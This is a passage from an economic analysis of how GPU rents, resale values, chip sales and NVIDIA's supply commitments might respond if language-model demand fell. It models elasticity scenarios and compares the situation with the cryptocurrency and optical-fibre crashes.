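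Nobody has published measurements of e for these uses, so the values in the next table are judgements based on the costs and bottlenecks described earlier.

| Use | What holds it back most | Plausible e |
|---|---|---|
| Recommenders and advertising | Shrinking gains from larger models; shortage of chips | 0.5–1 |
| Personalised video | GPU cost | Above 1 |
| Training software for self-driving cars | Useful data, regulation, money | 0.3–1 |
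| Training robot models | Data | Below 0.5 |
| AI weather forecasting | Data; few GPUs needed | Below 0.5 |
| Kilometre-scale climate simulation | Public budgets | About 1 |
| Screening drugs and materials with AI | Laboratories and trials | Below 0.5 |
| Detailed simulation of drug binding | GPU cost | Above 1 |
| Engineering simulation | Software licences, engineers' time | 0.3–1 |

Recommender systems matter most because they already use so many chips. Even a small rise in advertising revenue can quickly repay the hardware, so Meta has good reason to run its most valuable recommender projects even when GPU prices are high. Lower rents would add only projects that were not worth the money before. A glut could also increase use by ending the chip shortage that Meta's executives complain about, but this would happen only once, and further price cuts would then have less effect.

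Demand for personalised video could respond much more strongly. At October's rent, the five-second clip from the earlier example costs 32 cents to generate, more than Meta earns from an average user in a day. At the 30-cent floor, it would cost 3.5 cents. Demand could jump from very little to a great deal somewhere between those prices, which a formula with a constant e can't represent. But even at 3.5 cents a clip, people may not want enough generated video to pay for it.

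Binding simulations are the other promising case. On the earlier figures, simulating one compound with ESMACS costs about 60% as much as buying and testing a standard one. If GPU rents halved, that would fall to about 30%, and more chemists could afford to simulate several compounds for each one they tested. But the method's mixed accuracy would limit how much they relied on it.

Engineering companies often pay for simulation software according to how many processors or GPUs they use, so the licence can cost more than the hardware. Engineers also have to prepare each model and interpret the results. Cheaper GPUs would help these companies more if software makers cut their prices too.

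Taken together, these estimates suggest an overall e somewhat below 1 at first, with video the most likely reason for it to rise.

### Useful life and resale

Other users would need time to respond, and GPUs lose value while they wait. The accounts of the largest technology companies generally spread the cost of servers over five or six years. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, argues that this is too long. A $25,000 GPU costs $4,200 a year over six years but $8,300 over three, so a longer schedule raises reported profits. Burry estimates that the big technology companies will understate these costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*

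The research firm Alpine Macro disagrees. According to Ma, the firm points out that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. The rise in A100 rents in 2026 supports that view.

However, this evidence comes from years of shortage, when language-model companies would take almost any chip. Alpine Macro expects growing use of chatbots to keep old chips in use. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* makes a similar case for freely downloadable language models, which it says can run on rented GPUs for 12 to 35 cents per million output tokens. Ornn sells GPU price data and has an interest in an active rental market. Its argument may be right, but it would offer GPU owners little reassurance if demand for language models fell.

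GPUs also wear out. In 2024, Meta recorded about 220 faults in GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s. That is about nine faults per 100 chips a year, though not every fault destroys a GPU.

A glut could extend chips' useful lives in one way. Owners often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity and floor space, and they would have less reason to do so if they had power and space to spare.

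The resale price of a GPU depends on the rent it can still earn, minus running costs, so when rents fall, the resale price falls by a larger percentage. Suppose an H100 has three years left, customers rent it 70% of the time, and it costs 30 cents an hour to run, whether rented or idle.

| Rent per hour | Income over three years, after running costs |
|---|---|
| $2.74 | $42,500 |
| $1.37 | $17,300 |
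| $0.60 | $3,200 |

Halving the rent cuts the income by 59%, and a 78% fall in rent cuts it by 92%. Lenders that accept GPUs as security for loans would therefore lose much of their protection just when borrowers stopped paying. NVIDIA could lose money too, since it has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees for its cloud customers, according to CFi.CN. Cheap second-hand GPUs would also compete with its new ones.

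### Graphics cards after the cryptocurrency crashes

GPU sellers have already lost a large group of customers twice. Until 2022, people could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant earning it by running calculations on gaming cards. Ethereum's price fell by more than 90% from its peak during 2018, and mining stopped being profitable for many miners.

Card prices dropped quickly. AMD's RX 580, which had a list price of $229, sold for over $400 at the start of 2018 and around $200 at the end. NVIDIA's gaming revenue fell from $1.76 billion in the quarter to October 2018 to $954 million in the next, partly because shops still had unsold cards and partly because demand in China was weak. Gamers bought many of the cheaper cards, but NVIDIA's quarterly gaming revenue did not pass its earlier peak until October 2020, by which time the pandemic had increased interest in games.

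The second fall was more abrupt. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. Other cryptocurrencies could be mined with the same cards, but most paid miners a roughly fixed total reward. As more miners arrived, each one's share shrank, and for many it soon fell below the cost of electricity. Those miners switched off their cards or sold them. Used RTX 3080 cards, which had sold for well over $1,000 at the start of the year, cost around $500 by the autumn.

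NVIDIA's gaming revenue fell by 57% in six months, from $3.62 billion in the quarter ending April 2022 to $1.57 billion in the quarter ending October 2022, partly because the pandemic boom in computer sales ended. Gaming revenue took three years to return to its April 2022 level. NVIDIA's total revenue recovered in about one year, but only because language-model companies began buying data-centre GPUs in huge numbers. Lower prices alone did not restore sellers' income within a few months in either crash.

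Some mining companies moved into other work. CoreWeave, for example, began as an Ethereum miner and started renting out GPUs years before GPU rental became a large business.

The comparison overstates how easily data-centre GPUs could be resold. Millions of gamers wanted the miners' cards and had been waiting for prices to fall, while an H100 is of little use to a household. The sums were also much smaller, with NVIDIA's entire gaming revenue at its 2022 peak equal to about 3% of its data-centre revenue in the October 2026 quarter. But the comparison may understate new uses, since businesses can do much more with a data-centre GPU than miners could with a gaming card.

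### Optical fibre after 2001

The telecommunications crash is closer in scale. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre for an expected surge in internet traffic. By 2002, perhaps 5% of the long-distance fibre in the United States was carrying data. On busy routes such as New York to London, the price of capacity fell by around 90% within a few years.

Many network owners failed. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion, and an investor later bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million. The network kept running under its new owners, and data centres probably would too if their owners went bankrupt.

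The suppliers are a better guide to what might happen to NVIDIA. Revenue at Corning, the leading maker of optical fibre, fell from $7.1 billion in 2000 to $3.2 billion in 2002. It did not pass the 2000 figure until 2011, and by then much of Corning's business was glass for flat screens.

Internet traffic roughly doubled every year throughout this period, fast enough to take a network from 5% to 100% full in just over four years. But new equipment let each fibre carry far more data, so some fibre stayed unused for much longer. Cheap capacity helped video services such as YouTube, which started in 2005, though traffic would have grown at higher prices too.

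Fibre lasts for decades, so it could sit unused until these customers needed it. *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, contrasts it with AI chips, which usually lose their economic value within a few years. In the same article, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argues that cheap three-year-old chips would not help newcomers compete with technology giants that can afford the latest ones. His argument applies less to newcomers in robotics or biology, who have less need to match those companies.

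The buildings and grid connections of a data centre are more like fibre, because they can serve several generations of chips. The GPUs inside lose value much faster. If a dollar spent on new chips continues to buy 30% more computing power each year, it will buy 3.7 times as much after five years. A GPU that sat unused for those five years would be worth at most 27% of its original price, even if it still worked perfectly.

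## Working through a fall in language-model demand

Idle GPUs lose value so fast that other users would have to take them over within a few years. How much those users would have to increase their computing depends on how much they use now.

### Other demand by application

The table combines the earlier estimates. Each share is a percentage of the computing power of all AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents. The dates range from the end of 2025 for recommenders to the end of 2026 for self-driving cars.

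| Application | Share now | Growth | Could it use existing data centres? | Confidence in the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders and advertising | 3–17% | GPUs for training Meta's largest model doubled in a year | Yes | Low |
| Image and video generation | 0.5–5% | Probably fast, but unpublished | Yes | Very low |
| Self-driving cars | 1–3.5% | Tesla's clusters nearly tripled in under a year | For training and some simulation | Medium |
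| Public supercomputers | 1–2.5% | About 9% a year | Partly, and H100s suit it better than B300s | Medium |
| Drugs, proteins and materials | 0.1–0.5% | Fast, from a small base | Mostly | Medium |
| Robots | 0.1–0.3% | Fast, from a small base | For training and remote control | Medium |
| Weather and climate | under 0.3% | Slow, because public budgets limit it | Partly | High |
| Engineering, finance and other industry | under 1% | Unknown | Partly | Low |
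| Total | about 6–30% | | | |

Recommenders account for more than half of the uncertainty. The low figure is based on Meta's recommenders using half as much compute as outside estimates suggest, and it excludes every other company. The high figure is based on the outside estimates for Meta, with recommenders elsewhere using twice as much as Meta's. The range for images and video is little better than a guess.

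NVIDIA's sales by industry are a partial check on the table's range for self-driving cars. According to the *Q2 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the car industry bought $8 billion of equipment for its own sites in the twelve months to July 2026. That was about 2.6% of NVIDIA's revenue, which fits the range. NVIDIA also earns about $2.3 billion from computers inside cars. Together, these sales roughly equal the $10 billion it reports for physical AI, so robots may contribute very little to that figure.

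Finance, manufacturing and healthcare companies bought another $7 billion worth of GPUs. Some of these run chatbots, but Jane Street and Hudson River Trading use GPUs for automated trading, and Samsung uses them to calculate the patterns it prints on chips.

A total of 10% is a reasonable working figure. It is nearer the low end of the range because the high end is correct only if every generous assumption is true.

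### Three scenarios

Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power, all in use, with language models using 90 and everything else 10. The table shows how much other uses would have to grow to keep all 100 units busy if language-model demand fell, and how low the H100 rent would have to go, from October's $2.74 an hour, to produce that growth. That rent depends on e, the price elasticity of other demand. For now, assume that language-model companies do not respond to lower rents.

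| Language-model demand | Units left for other uses | Growth needed | Rent if e = 1 | Rent if e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops growing | 10 | none | $2.74 | $2.74 |
| Halves | 55 | 5.5 times | $0.50 | $1.17 |
| Falls by 80% | 82 | 8.2 times | $0.33 | $0.96 |

The first scenario looks harmless only because the table excludes chips that are already on order. If deliveries raised the total to 150 units while language models stayed at 90, other uses would have to grow sixfold, from 10 units to 60. That is a larger rise than would be needed if language-model demand halved with no new deliveries.

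An 80% fall would push rents close to the cost of running the machines, about 30 cents an hour, even if e is 1. If e is lower, some GPUs would stay switched off.

### If language-model demand halves

When language models drop from 90 units to 45, other uses have to go from 10 to 55, or 5.5 times as many. Rearranging the elasticity formula gives the rent at which they would:

P / P₀ = 5.5^(−1/e)

With an e of 1, the rent falls to 18% of its old level. With an e of 2, it falls to 43%.

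Every GPU is busy in both cases, but owners earn much less because all customers now pay the lower rent. Total rental income falls by 82% with an e of 1 and by 57% with an e of 2. Even if customers rent an H100 every hour, its owner needs about $1.01 an hour to recover the chip's $25,000 price over four years and pay the running costs. The rent of $1.17 with an e of 2 would just cover that, but the rent of $0.50 with an e of 1 would not.

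The gap closes only if e is at least about 0.77. If e were 0.5, other uses would only triple by the time the rent reached 30 cents. They would take 30 units and language models 45, leaving a quarter of the world's AI computing power idle. As judged earlier, e is somewhat below 1 at first, so some idle capacity is quite likely.

The result depends even more on the share of computing that other uses take at the start. The next table repeats the calculation with the low and high totals from the table of applications, and with the wider bounds of 2% and 49% derived from NVIDIA's revenue.

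| Other uses' share at the start | Growth needed | Rent if e = 1 | Rent if e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.5 times | $0.11 | $0.54 |
| 6% | 8.8 times | $0.31 | $0.92 |
| 10% | 5.5 times | $0.50 | $1.17 |
| 30% | 2.2 times | $1.26 | $1.86 |
| 49% | 1.5 times | $1.80 | $2.22 |

The rent could not stay at 11 cents, because owners would switch their machines off rather than accept it. But at 30%, owners could cover their costs with either elasticity. Better figures for recommenders would therefore improve the forecast most.

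Other uses would have to occupy another 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, and it is hard to see what that work would be. Three of the most generous cases from the earlier estimates total 6.7 million: 100 kilometre-scale climate projections a year (420,000), 1,000 drug projects that each simulate a million compounds (1.3 million), and 1.1 million humanoid robots with two B300s each (5 million). The robots don't exist yet, and few drug projects or climate centres could pay even the lower rents.

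Personalised video is the only use that could fill the gap alone. At 50 cents an hour, the five-second clip from the earlier example would cost about 6 cents to generate, compared with the 19 cents a day Meta earns from an average user. That might be cheap enough for some services. But the more efficient generators described earlier would need far fewer GPUs to make the same number of clips.

### When language-model companies also respond to price

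Cheaper computing would attract language-model companies too. Suppose their demand halves at the old rent, then partly recovers as the rent falls, while other uses have an e of 1.

| Elasticity of language-model demand | Rent | Units used by language models | Units used by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.50 | 45 | 55 |
| 0.5 | $1.03 | 73 | 27 |
| 1 | $1.51 | 82 | 18 |

Even a modest response roughly doubles the rent. Language models would also use most of the spare capacity, because they start from a much larger base. A glut could therefore end without other uses becoming a large part of the market.

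How strongly language-model companies respond to lower computing prices would depend on why demand fell. If businesses found that agents didn't do useful work, cheaper computing would win few of them back. If investors instead stopped covering the labs' losses, many customers would still want the product, and lower GPU rental prices could make it profitable to serve them.

### Why chip sales would fall further than use

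Chip sales could fall a long way even if every existing chip stayed in use.

Suppose the world starts a year with 100 units of computing power and ends it with 200, and owners replace a fifth of the original 100. Chipmakers sell 100 units for growth and 20 for replacement, or 120 in total. If growth stops the next year, owners need only replace a fifth of the 200, which is 40 units, so unit sales fall by two thirds. A dollar also buys about 30% more computing power each year, so those 40 units would cost as much as 31 did the year before, and revenue would fall by 74%.

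The world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown faster than in this example, tripling in 2025. If growth stopped after such a year, with the same rate of replacement, unit sales would fall by 73%.

Other uses would have to grow from 20 units to 100 in a single year to keep sales at 120 units while language models stayed at 180. Robotics and drug discovery might grow fivefold that quickly because they start small, but recommender systems almost certainly could not.

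The next table shows chip sales if language-model demand halves after the boom year, from 180 units to 90, while demand from other uses stays at 20. Owners retire a fifth of their chips each year, consistent with a useful life of about five years.

| Year | Units needed | Units left after retirements | New units bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| First year after the fall | 110 | 160 | 0 |
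| Second | 110 | 128 | 0 |
| Third | 110 | 102 | 8 |
| Fourth | 110 | 88 | 22 |

If other uses grew by 26% a year throughout, buyers would still need no new units for two years. They would then buy 28 units in the third year and 36 in the fourth, both less than a third of the boom level.

Real sales would not fall to exactly zero, since some companies would pay for faster or more efficient chips even in a glut. Lower rents would also increase use beyond what the table assumes. But use that appears only at very low rents would add few chip sales, because those rents wouldn't cover the price of a new GPU.

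### How long physical AI would take to catch up

NVIDIA's data-centre sales run at about $430 billion a year, 43 times its physical AI sales. Physical AI sales would take 16 years to reach that level if they grew 26% a year, the rate implied by NVIDIA's forecast of tenfold growth in ten years. They would take nine years at 50% a year, and more than five if they doubled every year. Even reaching half of present data-centre sales would take 13 years at 26% a year.

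GPUs bought in 2026 will probably be worn out or obsolete by the time physical AI creates enough demand to replace language models. Physical AI could support a future generation of data centres, but it is very unlikely to make up for lost language-model demand at current ones.

The spending that other uses of GPUs would have to replace is also growing. Fortune (2026) reports that NVIDIA expects the world to invest $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year in AI infrastructure by 2029 or 2030. The $100 billion it forecasts for physical AI in the mid-2030s would be about 3% of even the lower figure.

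### Whether other uses would fall too

In the scenario so far, other demand stays healthy while language-model demand falls. That is plausible if the cause is technical, such as software that lets a chatbot do the same work on half as many GPUs. Advertisers and drug companies would then have no reason to cut their own GPU use.

A financial crash would be different because many other GPU users depend on the same investors. Kress said on the August call that venture capital funds put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that the companies spend about 70% of such money on computing. Robotics, biology and materials start-ups compete with chatbot companies for this money. Investors who had lost heavily on language models might avoid anything called AI for several years.

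Advertising has its own revenue, but a recession would reduce it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a warning from Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. Households that lost wealth would buy less, so shops would advertise less. Meta would still run its recommenders but would probably delay buying new machines for them.

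Robot developers and Meta's recommendation systems would also stop regularly getting better language models that others had paid to develop, though robotics depends only weakly on these models.

If language-model demand halved and other demand at the old rent fell with it from 10 units to 8, other demand would have to grow 6.9-fold to fill the gap. With an e of 1, the rent that filled every GPU would be $0.40. If other demand fell to 5 units, it would have to grow elevenfold. The rent would then be $0.83 with an e of 2, but only $0.25 with an e of 1, which is less than the cost of running a GPU. Even a moderate link between the two kinds of demand could therefore leave GPUs idle instead of only lowering rents.

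A crash would also help other users in some ways. Ron Hetrick, a labour economist quoted by the Bulletin, complains that investment in AI has "starved everything to feed one mouth". Memory would be cheaper for makers of robots, cars and gaming computers, and engineers and electricity would be easier to find. But the loss of funding would be immediate, before these benefits had time to produce new demand.

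### Debts and supply commitments

NVIDIA has promised to buy far more than it now uses. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the accounts it published in November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Memory makes up a large part of these commitments, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* covers the previous quarter's figure.

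At October's gross margin, the goods NVIDIA sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion, so the $390 billion in commitments would cover more than three years of such costs. This is sensible if sales grow as fast as the company expects, but if they fell by two thirds, the same commitments would last about ten years, longer than any chip stays saleable. Kress said in August that the largest commitments fall in the first three years, and Kerravala reports that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

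NVIDIA might be able to cancel or renegotiate some orders, but its suppliers would then bear the loss. Even Huang had reportedly begun to doubt that the buying strategy was sustainable before he left, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*.

NVIDIA also has obligations to its customers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which leaves about $150 billion after the supply commitments. Under one arrangement, NVIDIA guarantees an AI cloud company a minimum income from part of a data centre, which helps the company borrow. In return, NVIDIA receives a share of any income above that minimum.

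In a glut, NVIDIA would have to pay on these guarantees just as its sales fell. If it had guaranteed $2 an hour for each of 100,000 GPUs and the market rent dropped to 50 cents, it would owe about $1.3 billion a year. The actual terms are not public, so these figures are only illustrative.

NVIDIA argues that its risk is limited because its GPUs are "fungible", meaning it can move them to other customers. This is a good defence if one lab fails while the others are short of computing, but a much weaker one if all the labs need less at once, since most of NVIDIA's other large customers also run language models. Kress expects labs that rely on NVIDIA's financial support to account for about a quarter of its business next year. On revenue of about $740 billion, that would be $185 billion, more than ten times what the four industries with published on-site sales bought in the year to July.

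NVIDIA could probably survive a severe fall in demand. It made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the October quarter and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. With a third of the revenue, the same gross margin and the same operating expenses, it would still make about $20 billion a quarter before any losses on its commitments. AI clouds that have borrowed to buy GPUs are much more vulnerable, because their interest payments stay the same when rents fall.

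Utilities are building power plants and transmission lines for data centres. If the data centres close, regulators may let the utilities recover the cost from households, including those that never used a chatbot. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin that much of the local equipment would probably be unnecessary, though long-distance lines would remain useful.

### Who expects what

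NVIDIA's case against a bust relies on changes in computing as well as the variety of its customers. In February 2026 Huang described three shifts, which Fortune summarises as moves from ordinary processors to GPUs, from older machine learning to generative AI, and then to agents. He said lower costs and higher revenue had fully paid for the first two, while agents would need new investment.

The first shift is the strongest part of this argument. Meta's advertising results support it, and a company that has moved its recommenders to GPUs is unlikely to move them back. But once the move is complete, the company needs GPUs only for replacements and gradual growth, which would not double demand again. NVIDIA's recent growth depends much more on agents. In August, Huang said that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using AI directly, and that most AI use had recently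 become agentic.

In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, the economist Storm expects the boom to end in a crash. He argues that demand for GPUs comes mainly from a small circle of companies that invest in one another, that customers will not pay enough to cover the costs, and that AI data centres are hard to use for anything else.

Storm wrote in late 2025. Over the following year, GPU rents rose and NVIDIA's revenue doubled, contrary to his view of demand. He also overstates how specialised the chips are, since an unmodified H100 can run a recommender, a weather forecast or a protein model. His stronger point is that the equipment loses 20–30% of its value each year, so an owner can't wait long for new customers.

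Rapid ageing would hurt GPU owners but help chipmakers, because customers would need replacements sooner. If owners retired 30% of their chips a year instead of 20%, buyers in the earlier example would need new chips in the second year after the fall, not the third.

*Maybe there is no AI bubble* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) suggests a third outcome, in which governments keep the data centres running even if consumers lose interest. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that authoritarian governments want generative AI for surveillance because it can search through people's messages and speech. Most of this surveillance would still use language models, so it would reduce the fall in demand for them without showing that other uses could make up for it. The article does not estimate how much computing the surveillance would need.

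Others hope a bust would leave something useful behind. Kayser-Bril notes that Wikipedia grew out of the dot-com bust. The Bulletin is doubtful about the chips but accepts that some data centres could take on less demanding work.

The hopeful view is easy to defend for science, because research needs so little of the total. One per cent of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 equals 200,000 H100s, more GPUs than the four large GPU supercomputers listed earlier have combined. At 30 cents an hour per GPU, a government could run them for about $530 million a year, though scientists would have to adapt much of their software. That would be a bargain for researchers, but it wouldn't help the owners of the other 99%.

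### Figures to watch

A few published figures could show whether other demand is growing fast enough to matter.

| Figure | Latest value | Sign that other demand is taking over |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's on-site sales to cars, finance, manufacturing and healthcare | $15 billion a year | They grow faster than NVIDIA's total sales for several quarters |
| NVIDIA's physical AI sales | About $10 billion a year | They reach $18 billion by August 2027, a pace that would bring $100 billion by 2030 |
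| Meta's spending on chips for recommenders | Not published | It keeps rising while Meta cuts spending on language models |
| H100 rents and hours rented | $2.74 an hour; hours not published | Rents recover after a fall, with AI labs renting a smaller share of the hours |
| Cost of a five-second generated clip | About 32 cents, by the earlier estimate | Video services make a profit at market rents |

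GPU rents are easy to misread on their own, because high rents could mean that language-model companies are still short of GPUs. The most useful disclosure would be a breakdown of AI clouds' revenue by what customers use the GPUs for.

NVIDIA's supply commitments may signal trouble earlier than its sales do. If the commitments keep rising while rents fall and AI labs hand back GPUs, NVIDIA is committing to supply that its customers may no longer need. Payments on its guarantees would be a later but clearer sign, because they would show that AI clouds could not find enough customers at the rents they had promised their lenders.
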